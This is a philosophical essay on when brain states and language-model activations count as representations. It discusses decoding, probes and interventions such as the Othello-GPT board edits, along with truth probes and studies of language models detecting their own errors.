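Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which could depend on how higher-level computations use the state. One could look for such evidence by teaching the monkey a new task, such as pressing a button on the left when the dots move up. If applying a current to the same cells then made the monkey press that button, the cells would not be limited to driving the eyes upward. This would not be decisive, because learning could have added a relay from the cells to the hand.

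A more demanding task would be to predict where a moving dot will come out from behind a screen. The monkey would have to combine the dot's direction with its speed and the time since it disappeared. If, at many speeds and delays, changing the cells' activity changed the prediction just as a change in the dot's direction would, we could explain all these results by assuming that the activity stands for direction in a calculation about the dot. We could still trace the causes one by one, but without that assumption it would be hard to explain why the monkey's predictions are usually right.

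Krakauer and Ramsey accept cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis, and doubt only that anyone has produced compelling evidence that neural states serve as representations.

Others defend the word on the grounds that a list of relays doesn't show which cause is most relevant. Light and the retina help to cause the response in MT, just as the dots do. According to *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), neuroscientists treat the object in the environment as the most relevant cause, because they want to know how perception and movement connect an animal to its surroundings. Saying that the cells represent the dots' motion makes this choice clear. That is an advantage, but Egan can accept it, since picking out the important causes is one of the purposes she gives the gloss.

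The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* questions whether a neuron that receives a signal is as passive as the word "relay" suggests. The neuron responds to patterns in its input, and physically different inputs can fit the same pattern, so the low-level details often don't matter. This is a good reason to describe causes in terms of patterns, but it doesn't show that the patterns have content. A vending machine also responds to a pattern when it accepts any disc with the right size and weight, but the disc doesn't represent anything to the machine.

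### Used and usable information

Neuroscientists often look for representations by training a statistical model to work out the stimulus from brain recordings, a method called decoding. If the model does better than chance on new recordings, those recordings contain information about the stimulus. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and Richmond (2026) compare concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. The distinction in their title matters here because a system may not use all the information that it could use.

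Information can also be usable by one decoder and not by another. Imagine two cells that are either both active or both silent when a face is in view. When there is no face, exactly one of them is active. Together they carry perfect information about the face, but a later cell that simply adds its inputs and fires above some threshold can't extract it. A threshold high enough to keep that cell silent when only one input is active will also make it miss every face that leaves both inputs silent. A researcher with a more complex decoder could extract the information. Pohl and colleagues explain that many researchers use only linear decoders for this reason, assuming that a single later neuron or layer could read whatever a linear decoder can.

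Decoding information from brain activity shows only that the brain could use that information. Pohl and colleagues imagine activity that spills over from the cells that represent an apple's ripeness into a neighbouring area. A decoder could tell from that area whether the apple is ripe, and even predict whether the person will eat it, although the area plays no part in the decision.

Researchers can get better evidence that the brain uses neural activity by keeping the stimulus the same and testing whether the activity predicts differences in behaviour. Bradley and colleagues used an image of a transparent rotating cylinder, which can appear to turn in either direction. Activity in MT predicted which direction the viewer would report. Changes in the image can't explain this result, because the image was ambiguous throughout, but activity elsewhere in the brain might have caused both the MT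 response and the report. Stimulating the cells directly, as Salzman and colleagues did, therefore gives stronger evidence that the brain uses them.

Whether it matters that a network uses the information in a layer depends on the question. An engineer may take a layer from a network trained on one task and reuse it for another. Information that the original network didn't use can still help with the new task, but it doesn't help explain what the original network did.

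Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, set a higher standard than use. They proposed that neural activity represents something only if it correlates with that thing and helps to cause behaviour. It must also be the only activity with this causal role, so that removing it blocks the behaviour, and it must have a purpose that determines when it misrepresents. The demand for an exclusive role seems too strong. A controller with two speed gauges may work perfectly well after losing one, but the lost gauge may still have been representing the speed.

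### Inferring what nobody has observed

Behaviour may also be evidence for representations, alongside correlations and interventions. Aizawa defends this inference in *Evidence for Representation*. It is an example of abduction, in which scientists infer a hypothesis because it explains what they have observed. In 1957 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner dismissed such explanations of speech, complaining that psychologists construct ideas with precisely the properties needed to account for what people say. Aizawa replies that respected scientists also reason this way. He argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning work on how nerve cells produce electrical signals.

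The psychologist Edward Tolman used abduction in 1948, when he proposed that rats find their way through mazes with cognitive maps. Nobody had yet found anything in the brain that looked like such a map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded hippocampal cells, later called place cells, that responded to a rat's location. Aizawa argues that scientists had a reason to believe in the maps before they had the recordings, and that the two kinds of evidence now support each other.

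This answers Skinner's general suspicion of unobserved causes better than it answers Krakauer and Ramsey. Aizawa distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation, which is meant to tell us how to choose between rival hypotheses. Krakauer and Ramsey have a rival hypothesis, so we need some way to choose. Both hypotheses explain the results of the experiment with the drifting dots. A map is a better explanation than a simple chain of responses when it explains something the chain doesn't. For example, a rat that has learned only a series of turns should be lost when its usual route is closed, while a rat with a map could take a new route in the right direction.

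Showing that a rat has a map doesn't show which cells make up the map, and Aizawa admits that nobody has yet explained how to combine evidence from behaviour and from single cells. Intervening on particular cells can help. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated place cells for a location where an animal had previously found a reward. The animal behaved as if it were there, although it was somewhere else.

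Sprevak and Fallon report a related proposal by Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan, who think the debate has relied too heavily on the idea that single neurons encode information in their spikes. In their view, to posit a neural representation is to posit a hidden structure that governs the behaviour of the whole organism, and which could take many physical forms. If they are right, recording from one cell at a time could miss the representation altogether.

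### Commands and triggers

In all these cases the supposed representation is about how things are. Neuroscientists also say the brain represents commands, which are carried out or not, rather than true or false. Ward calls a state "directive" if it shapes what a system does, and asks when such a state is a representation.

Some directive states only trigger behaviour. When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract. Ward thinks that calling the firing a command to contract would add nothing to the explanation that the firing causes the contraction. She treats such triggers as the directive counterpart of Ramsey's detectors.

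Suppose a state in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, leads a monkey to grasp an object. The monkey may use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on where its hand starts and how slippery or awkwardly shaped the object is, but all these movements end in a grasp. If we say that the state represents grasping, we can explain why the monkey keeps achieving this outcome as conditions change.

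On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. This makes the state decouplable from any particular behaviour, rather than from a stimulus. The contribution is specific if small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. States in the cerebellum that keep the body balanced help a person throw a ball, but they help with many other actions too, so they don't represent throwing. The state must be able to produce different behaviours, but it doesn't have to actually do so. A monkey's premotor state would qualify even if the monkey always grasped in the same way, as long as the state would lead to a different movement when something blocked the usual one.

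Ward contrasts her criterion with one reading of a proposal by the philosopher Carolyn Price. On that reading, a state can be a command if the behaviour it causes serves different purposes on different occasions. For example, a bacterium may use its tail to find food at one time and to escape danger at another. Ward objects that these different purposes don't show what happens inside the bacterium, where the processes might be too simple to involve commands. Her criterion avoids this problem because it depends on how a particular inner state produces its effects.

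The criterion depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A motoneuron contacts its muscle at many points, and could cause a contraction by releasing its chemical signal at different sets of these points. Similarly, the heart can circulate blood by beating 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are different behaviours, both cases involve representations of commands after all. Ward suggests two replies. One is that scientists' explanatory interests determine which differences matter, but then a state might be a representation for one purpose and not for another. The other is that two behaviours are different only if the consumer of the state treats them as different. She admits that this needs more work, partly because it risks being circular.

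Body temperature is a good test of Ward's criterion. If a mammal's brain contains a target temperature, as physiologists often suppose, the target can lead the animal to shiver, sweat or move into the shade. In a fever the target rises slightly, and so does the body's temperature. The target therefore makes a specific contribution to the outcome through several behaviours, so it is a representation by Ward's criterion. That result seems acceptable, and it shows that a command can be quite simple and that a system can have one without being able to check whether it measures its own temperature accurately.

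A marble in a bowl is a harder case for Ward's criterion. Wherever you release the marble, it ends up at the lowest point, taking a different path from each side. Changing the bowl's shape slightly changes where the marble stops. The shape therefore makes a specific contribution to where the marble stops and isn't tied to one path, but it isn't a command to go there. Ward could exclude the bowl by requiring a consumer, since nothing in the bowl uses its shape to select a movement, whereas an animal's brain can use a target temperature to select between shivering and sweating. She mentions a consumer only as a possible way to decide which behaviours are different, but the bowl suggests that her criterion needs one anyway.

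## Testing language models for information, use and misrepresentation

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's cells, and they can rarely change one variable without changing others. In an artificial network, researchers can read every internal value, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. Philosophers have used this access to design experiments that test whether the internal states of language models meet criteria for representation.

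A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The numbers it calculates for a particular input are its activations. Its weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, stay the same from one input to the next. When philosophers ask whether a language model represents something, the candidate vehicle is usually a pattern of activations.

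### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding begins with the kind of explanation engineers give when a model fails. Suppose the language model BERT is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some component of BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented this one.

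Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- They carry information about the property.
- The system uses this information to perform a task.
- The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She takes these from existing theories, including Shea's, and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

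To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, much as neuroscientists decode a stimulus from brain recordings. The probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be smaller than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. Suppose half the sentences in a set have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If a probe's average error on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of mutual information about whether the subject is singular.

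To test for use, researchers remove the information and see whether the model does worse. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural leaves both at 50%, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its predictions may be worse, but the edit has disturbed tense. Harding therefore requires the output to get worse in the specific way expected from losing that property.

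Nobody knows in advance how a model's later layers read its activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Let h be the activations, a(h) the same activations after an edit, and g(h) the probabilities that a probe g gives to "singular" and "plural". The edit removes the information if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every suitable probe, which means that each probe becomes less certain. A suitable probe is successful and could plausibly read the activations as the later layers do. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise one of those properties might explain the worse output.

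To test for misrepresentation, an experimenter corrects the activations instead of removing information from them. The experimenter edits the activations for "waltzes" so that the probes move towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word. Harding measures the correction by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 25%, its divergence from the truth is 2 bits, and an edit that raises the probability to 50% reduces the divergence to 1 bit.

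These tests are ideals, since nobody can train every suitable probe or check every other property. Harding expects real experiments to come closer to the ideal in some respects than in others. Some properties may also be inseparable, in that no edit can change the probes' outputs for one without changing their outputs for another. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent, so the disjunction problem can recur in experiments.

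### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so one can't tell its present colour just from the move that placed it.

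Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. They trained it only to predict the next move and gave it no information about the board, the discs or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. The model might have memorised games, so they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model again without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of the game tree, the set of all possible games. The model's top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time.

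Yetman uses this result to argue against the view that language models only look up stored answers, since a table of past games has no entry for a new game. But he denies that good performance by itself shows that a system has representations. Suppose a driver, Maha, is picking up her children from school and starts from somewhere new. She may have a map, but she could also get there by trying every road, or by a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Her arrival alone does not show which method she used.

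Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for similar probes on a network with random weights.

The random network also shows why a successful probe is evidence of information but not of use. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of squares, and the probe did better than that, so even the random network's activations carry some information about the board. But the network's predicted moves were nearly always illegal, so it wasn't using that information to play.

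The 2024 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses the same experiment and describes how a probe could mislead us about the trained model too. The activations might preserve only the list of moves. If the probe had learned the rules of Othello during its own training, it could work out the board from that list, even though the model never did. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes simple, as neuroscientists do with linear decoders. Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels to check that it isn't powerful enough to memorise them.

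To find out whether the model used its internal board, Li and colleagues edited it by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They left the list of moves as it was. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, which the model can't have learned to handle by copying examples, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

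*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a crow that calls out legal moves. Suppose someone finds what looks like the crow's own copy of the game and rearranges it. If the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it was using the copy.

The editing experiment is strong evidence that Othello-GPT meets Harding's criterion of use. It also bears on misrepresentation, because after the edit the internal board has a black disc where the moves have left a white one, and the model predicts moves that are legal on the false board. Harding's own test would start with a mistake the model makes without intervention. An experimenter would find a position where the model predicts an illegal move and the probe decodes a square incorrectly, correct that square in the model's internal state, and see whether the prediction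 becomes legal. Such mistakes are rare in this model, but a version trained on human championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, so it would provide more cases to test.

### What later work found about the board

Li and colleagues had little success with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, and concluded that the model's internal board had a more complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

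Black's discs are "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's, so the activation pattern for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. No single weighted sum of activations can therefore represent black throughout the game. Linear probes classified at most 75% of squares correctly when trained to label them black, white or empty, but about 99.6% when trained to label them mine, yours or empty. The failure of the first probes was poor evidence that the information was missing, or even hard to read.

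Knowing the format also made the edits simpler. Li and colleagues had changed the activations through repeated small adjustments, while Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. They could also remove a disc from the internal board.

| Edit to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour, by Li and colleagues' method, on possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
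| Changing a disc's colour, by Li and colleagues' method, on impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's colour by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual summary of how the model works: it first updates its internal board, then uses the board to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the model often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Late in the game, most of the empty squares may be legal moves, so the model could have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Yet editing the board still changed its late-game predictions in the expected way, with only 0.112 errors on average. The model therefore seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

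A more serious limit appears when a model has to learn something new about the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several kinds of network to predict Othello moves. They then gave each network a small new task in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should be able to give different labels to lists that lead to different positions.

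A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not taught the network to use the board for other purposes. The networks tended to group together positions that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to predict the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

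These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. An error rate of 1.7% over 64 squares leaves about one wrong square per board, and training a model to predict legal moves doesn't penalize errors that don't change which moves are legal. The editing experiments show that a model uses its internal board for the task it learned, but not that it can use the board for anything else.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with larger models. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict the moves. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in linking the moves to the board without supervision, and they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the internal board is a peculiarity of one small network. These results are evidence that the models contain information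 about the board, but only interventions can show that the larger models use it as Othello-GPT does.

Yetman's example of an intervention on a large model trained on ordinary text is a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a pattern of activations associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its original level, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can cause talk about the bridge, but it is less clear what the pattern does at its usual level, since Harding warns that moving activations far outside their normal range may produce strange behaviour.

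### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman draws on the same kinds of experiment but sets out the conditions differently. On his account, an internal state represents a feature of the world, or of the system's input, if four things are true:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system can use this information to guide behaviour related to the feature.
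- *Behaviour*: using the information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, so that small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt what it does.
- *Role*: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto illustrates how the four conditions fit together. It carries information about the streets, and a visitor can exploit that information by using the map to navigate. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit it. The map enables the visitor to find the way from many starting points, and reading it helps cause each turn. Yetman holds that the four conditions are together sufficient for representation, and takes no position on whether each is necessary.

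He thinks Othello-GPT meets all the criteria. The linear probes show that its activations carry information about the board in a form that later layers could use. The edits show that these activations causally affect which moves the model chooses.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, and Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. A person's map of Toronto should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

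Vafa and colleagues' results favour Harding here. If we say only that such a network represents the board, we should expect it to do well on new tasks about the board, and it doesn't. Its failures are unsurprising if we say instead that it represents the board for the purpose of finding legal moves. Yetman could reply that behaviour is only ever robust within some range of conditions, which he accepts when he discusses shortcuts like Maha's right turns. But then his claims about representation would also depend on which behaviour we want to explain, and he would differ from Harding only in degree.

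### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants to explain failures as well as successes. Yetman leaves it out of his conditions. He argues that accuracy isn't enough for success, since someone can hold an accurate map the wrong way round. It isn't always needed either. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing without an account of how the system uses the state, so we don't need misrepresentation to tell which states are representations. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that can never be false.

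Harding's best reply is that her criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and both maps meet it. The map of the highways already misrepresents the side streets, as the driver would discover by taking one. The accurate map would be wrong if the city moved a street. A counterexample would have to be a representation that could not be wrong. Harding also says that misrepresenting a property will "typically – though not always" make performance worse, so she can accept the driver's success. Knowledge is not a counterexample either, because a belief that counts as knowledge could usually have been false, in which case it would not have been knowledge.

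The map of the highways is a bigger problem for Harding's test than for her criterion, because the test counts a state as misrepresenting something only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting a side street doesn't help a driver who never leaves the highway, so on that trip the test detects no misrepresentation, although the map is wrong. If two mistakes cancel out, correcting only one makes the output worse. The test can therefore confirm that a state is wrong, but a state may still be wrong when the test detects no error.

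Yetman's four conditions include no standard of correctness, which is a stronger reason for keeping the criterion. The fire alarm with crossed wires carried as much information as the good one, and Yetman says a representation can enable robust failure as easily as robust success. If a state usually occurs with black discs and sometimes with white ones, we can say under his conditions that the correlation is imperfect, but not that the state is *mistaken* when the disc is white. Harding gets a standard from the task, because an illegal move is a bad output and we can trace it to a wrong square.

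Neither account fully answers Ramsey's objection about the firing pin, which also carries information that the gun uses. If a jolt moves the pin, holding it back would improve the result, so the pin even passes a version of Harding's test for misrepresentation. Yetman can appeal to robustness, as Shea does. That reply fits Othello-GPT better than it fits a gun, because whether a move is legal depends on many squares, and changing one square has different effects on different boards.

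### Text, training and the world

Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. Harding avoids the question by choosing a task for the model and asking what the model represents relative to that task. Goldstein and Levinstein address the question directly, drawing five conditions from a survey of theories of representation and arguing that language models satisfy each one.

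| Condition | Evidence they give |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes read the Othello board from activations |
| The states help to cause behaviour | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| Reasoning with the states follows familiar patterns | GPT-4 judges whether an object counts as a mop much as people do |
| Relations among the states mirror relations in the world | Models relate colours and directions to one another much as people do |
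| Selection or learning produced the states | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions, information and use. Musker and Pavlick varied an object's design, its shape and what someone did with it, and asked GPT-4 whether it was a mop. The model's answers depended on these factors in roughly the way people's do. But Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 reasons with a model of causes, because they had seen only its answers.

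The evidence about structure has a similar gap. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired names and codes at random. When they changed all the codes but preserved the relations between the colours, the model did just as well, at 36%. Its answers therefore depend on how colours relate to one another. Goldstein and Levinstein add that other researchers found some of the same relations among the vectors for colour words, but this doesn't show that the model uses those relations between vectors to answer.

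The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a match between the structure of a model's states and the structure of something in the world counts as representation only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. This is the same requirement that distinguished a map from a thermostat's metal strip. Williams sees a particular difficulty for models that handle only text. If a model succeeds just by producing suitable words, a match with patterns in the text might explain its success without reference to cities or colours.

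According to Harding, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that the roles states play inside a model cannot by themselves determine what in the world the states refer to, and that the model's task must also involve the world. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this tuning encourages the model to perform tasks that involve the world.

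Suppose raters reward a model for correctly saying which of two cities is further north. An internal state that matches the cities' positions helps the model earn the reward, so training may give the state the function of tracking those positions, which fits teleosemantics well. But raters can reward only the answers they believe are correct, so if they share a mistake about the two cities, they will reward the wrong answer. One could then argue about whether the state's function is to track the cities' positions or the raters' beliefs about them, much as philosophers argue about whether a frog's cell represents food or small dark things.

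Goldstein and Levinstein think that even predicting text can select for states that track the world. A model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it represents some physics. They admit that gradient descent, the usual method of training, adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, while mutations in evolution are random. But they see no reason this should matter to teleosemantics, since both processes keep what works.

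Othello-GPT can't settle what models trained on text represent. A computer generated its training games by choosing legal moves at random. No physical discs were involved, so the "board" is just the position that the rules determine from the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which allows some sequences and forbids others.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. One of the people then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus can't connect the description to anything, because it has only met patterns of symbols. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too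 small to see, but they are not sure whether it would represent the catapult. They also note that the objection is much weaker against models that take in images as well as text.

Poth and Schuster instead hold that representation in AI is a different notion. The word does have a looser meaning in machine learning, where, as Harding notes, people often call any intermediate activation a representation. If researchers mean only this, their claims don't bear on whether a network meets Ramsey's challenge. But the explanation that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb needs the stricter notion, because it attributes an error to the model. The looser use also doesn't rule out that some states in a network meet the stricter conditions.

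### What a belief would require

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations but find the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and it isn't clear that a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as attempts to reach a goal.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for calling a language model's internal state a belief. Yetman says their conditions are more specific than his because they concern information about truth. Othello-GPT's activations may represent a square as black, but a model with beliefs would need states that mark statements on many subjects as true or false.

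- *Accuracy*: the states should generally mark true statements as true and false ones as false.
- *Coherence*: the verdicts should fit together, so that a model doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity*: truth should have the same kind of internal marker whatever the subject, whether geography or chemistry.
- *Use*: the model should rely on these states when it decides what to output, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

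An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows why accuracy isn't enough. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a 30-billion-parameter language model, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate on the original six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of those statements, in some cases to below chance. A marker of truth would not accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

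These conditions are stricter because a belief has a wider job than other representations. A state can represent the colour of one square by helping a model choose legal moves, even if the model cannot use it for anything else. To believe that Paris is in France, a system must be able to combine that belief with its other beliefs and use it to answer questions its trainers did not anticipate.

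## Whether artificial systems detect their own errors

Suppose a language model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An error signal could arise during training, inside a single run of the trained network, in text that the model writes and reads back, or in the results of its actions.

Suppose a language model in training is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Sydney" a high probability, but the text continues with "Canberra". A separate training program calculates the error and adjusts the model's weights to make the mistake less likely. The network doesn't calculate this error or use it to revise its current state, and the adjustments normally stop before the public uses the model. A comparison made only in training doesn't count under the strict version of the expectation test.

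After training, the model runs through its layers once for each token it produces. A later layer can override an earlier one, for example by favouring "Canberra" when the earlier layer favoured "Sydney". But no new input arrives during the run, so no prediction about further input can fail. Nor does anything travel back to change the earlier layer. The network that mistook painted wrinkles for age has the same limitations.

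Engineers can train networks to correct errors in their own internal states. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a transformer that repeatedly updates its internal state. During training, the researchers randomly corrupted some of the values in that state, so to do well, the network had to learn to find and correct wrong values before continuing. Such a network can check a value only against its original input and its other values.

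An ordinary language model adds each token it produces to its input, and it can use stored activations from earlier tokens when it produces later ones. After writing "Sydney" as Australia's capital, it can compare that word with other things it has learned and continue with "no, Canberra". The trained network itself makes this comparison and changes what it does next. The drawback is that the model produced the new input itself.

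An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and get input from outside. If an agent expects Australia's capital to be "Sydney" but looks it up and reads "Canberra", that result doesn't depend on what it expected. Dropping "Sydney" is not enough to pass the test, because a model that always repeats its latest search result would do the same without having expected anything. An experimenter could give the same search result to one agent that expected "Sydney" and another that expected "Canberra". If only the first rechecks the conclusions it drew from "Sydney", the failed expectation has affected what it did.

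An ordinary trained language model can therefore pass the test only by reading text, whether its own or from outside. Even then, it revises its activations but not its weights, so unless something saves the correction, the model starts the next conversation with "Sydney" again.

### Wrong by whose standard?

A false statement may not be an error for a system whose task is to predict text. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues this in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue with the AI researcher John Wentworth about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, Petersen thinks it misrepresents the earth only as a false Wikipedia article does, through the people who read it. A naturalistic theory of representation needs a system to have states that are wrong "by its own lights", or by the system's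 own standard. A language model seems to meet that standard as long as it predicts the next words.

Wentworth points out that the disjunction problem also affects interpretability. If a picture of a cow at night sometimes triggers a network's activation pattern for horses, a researcher who looks only at correlations will miss the mistake. Wentworth suggests asking what training optimised the pattern to do, which is the teleosemantic answer, though he doesn't commit to it. For a language model, this answer may not remove Petersen's worry. If training optimised the pattern only for predicting text about horses, the pattern may have no function that concerns horses themselves.

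One reader, commenting on the dialogue, proposes a different standard. A horse pattern that responds to a cow is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the system predicts brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the pattern may mean *horse or cow at night*. If it confidently predicts a horse and the light shows a cow, it was wrong. The reader prefers this standard to teleosemantics because people can be right or wrong about things that never mattered to their survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. Another reader suggests looking at future selection instead of past selection. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the pattern then stops responding to cows, its earlier responses to cows were malfunctions. This is close to Buckner's theory, on which content depends on what the system's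 corrections make the pattern better at detecting.

The first reader's standard applies even to a system that deals only with text. Suppose a detective story has put the butler in the cellar, but a model's internal state places him in the garden. The model will then predict the next page badly, so its state is wrong by the standard Petersen gives it. His argument shows that a false sentence is not by itself evidence of an internal error, but not that a text predictor can't have one. However, if every text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, representing it that way would cause no failed predictions about text, so it wouldn't count as a mistake by the first reader's standard.

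Training can also set standards other than predicting text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, note that developers may later tune a model for success at a task. A model rewarded for correct answers fails by one of its own training standards when it answers "Sydney", but this doesn't show whether it can detect the failure.

### Checking an answer after giving it

A model could not detect such a failure if its only measure of confidence were the strength of the signal that picked the answer, because the answer it gave is always the one with the strongest signal. To detect the failure, the model needs a second evaluation that is at least partly independent of the first.

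Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for error detection in Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. They asked it 7,227 general knowledge questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. Without telling it which answers were wrong, they then showed it its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt. The model always gave its most probable answer, so a second attempt couldn't improve through random choice.

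Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Of every 1,000 questions, it got about 245 wrong at first and recognised about 78 of these as errors. It changed nearly all of those 78, along with about 45 wrong answers it had endorsed. Roughly a third of the new answers were right.

The model seems to evaluate an answer before anyone asks it to. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer. These activations can't depend on the later instruction to check, because the model processes text in order. Given one wrong answer that the model later rejected and one that it endorsed, the probe correctly distinguished them about 96% of the time. The best prediction from the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence was right about 72% of the time.

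Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that the model uses this signal. When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about three quarters of that ability. Removing those activations from an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal.

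This is much like the controller with two speed gauges. One process produces the answer, another evaluates it, and a disagreement between them can lead the model to change the answer. But both processes use the same weights. If the training text repeated a falsehood often enough, both would probably treat it as true, just as two gauges on one faulty cable would show the same wrong speed. This kind of check can fail often, as it did when the model endorsed 68% of the errors.

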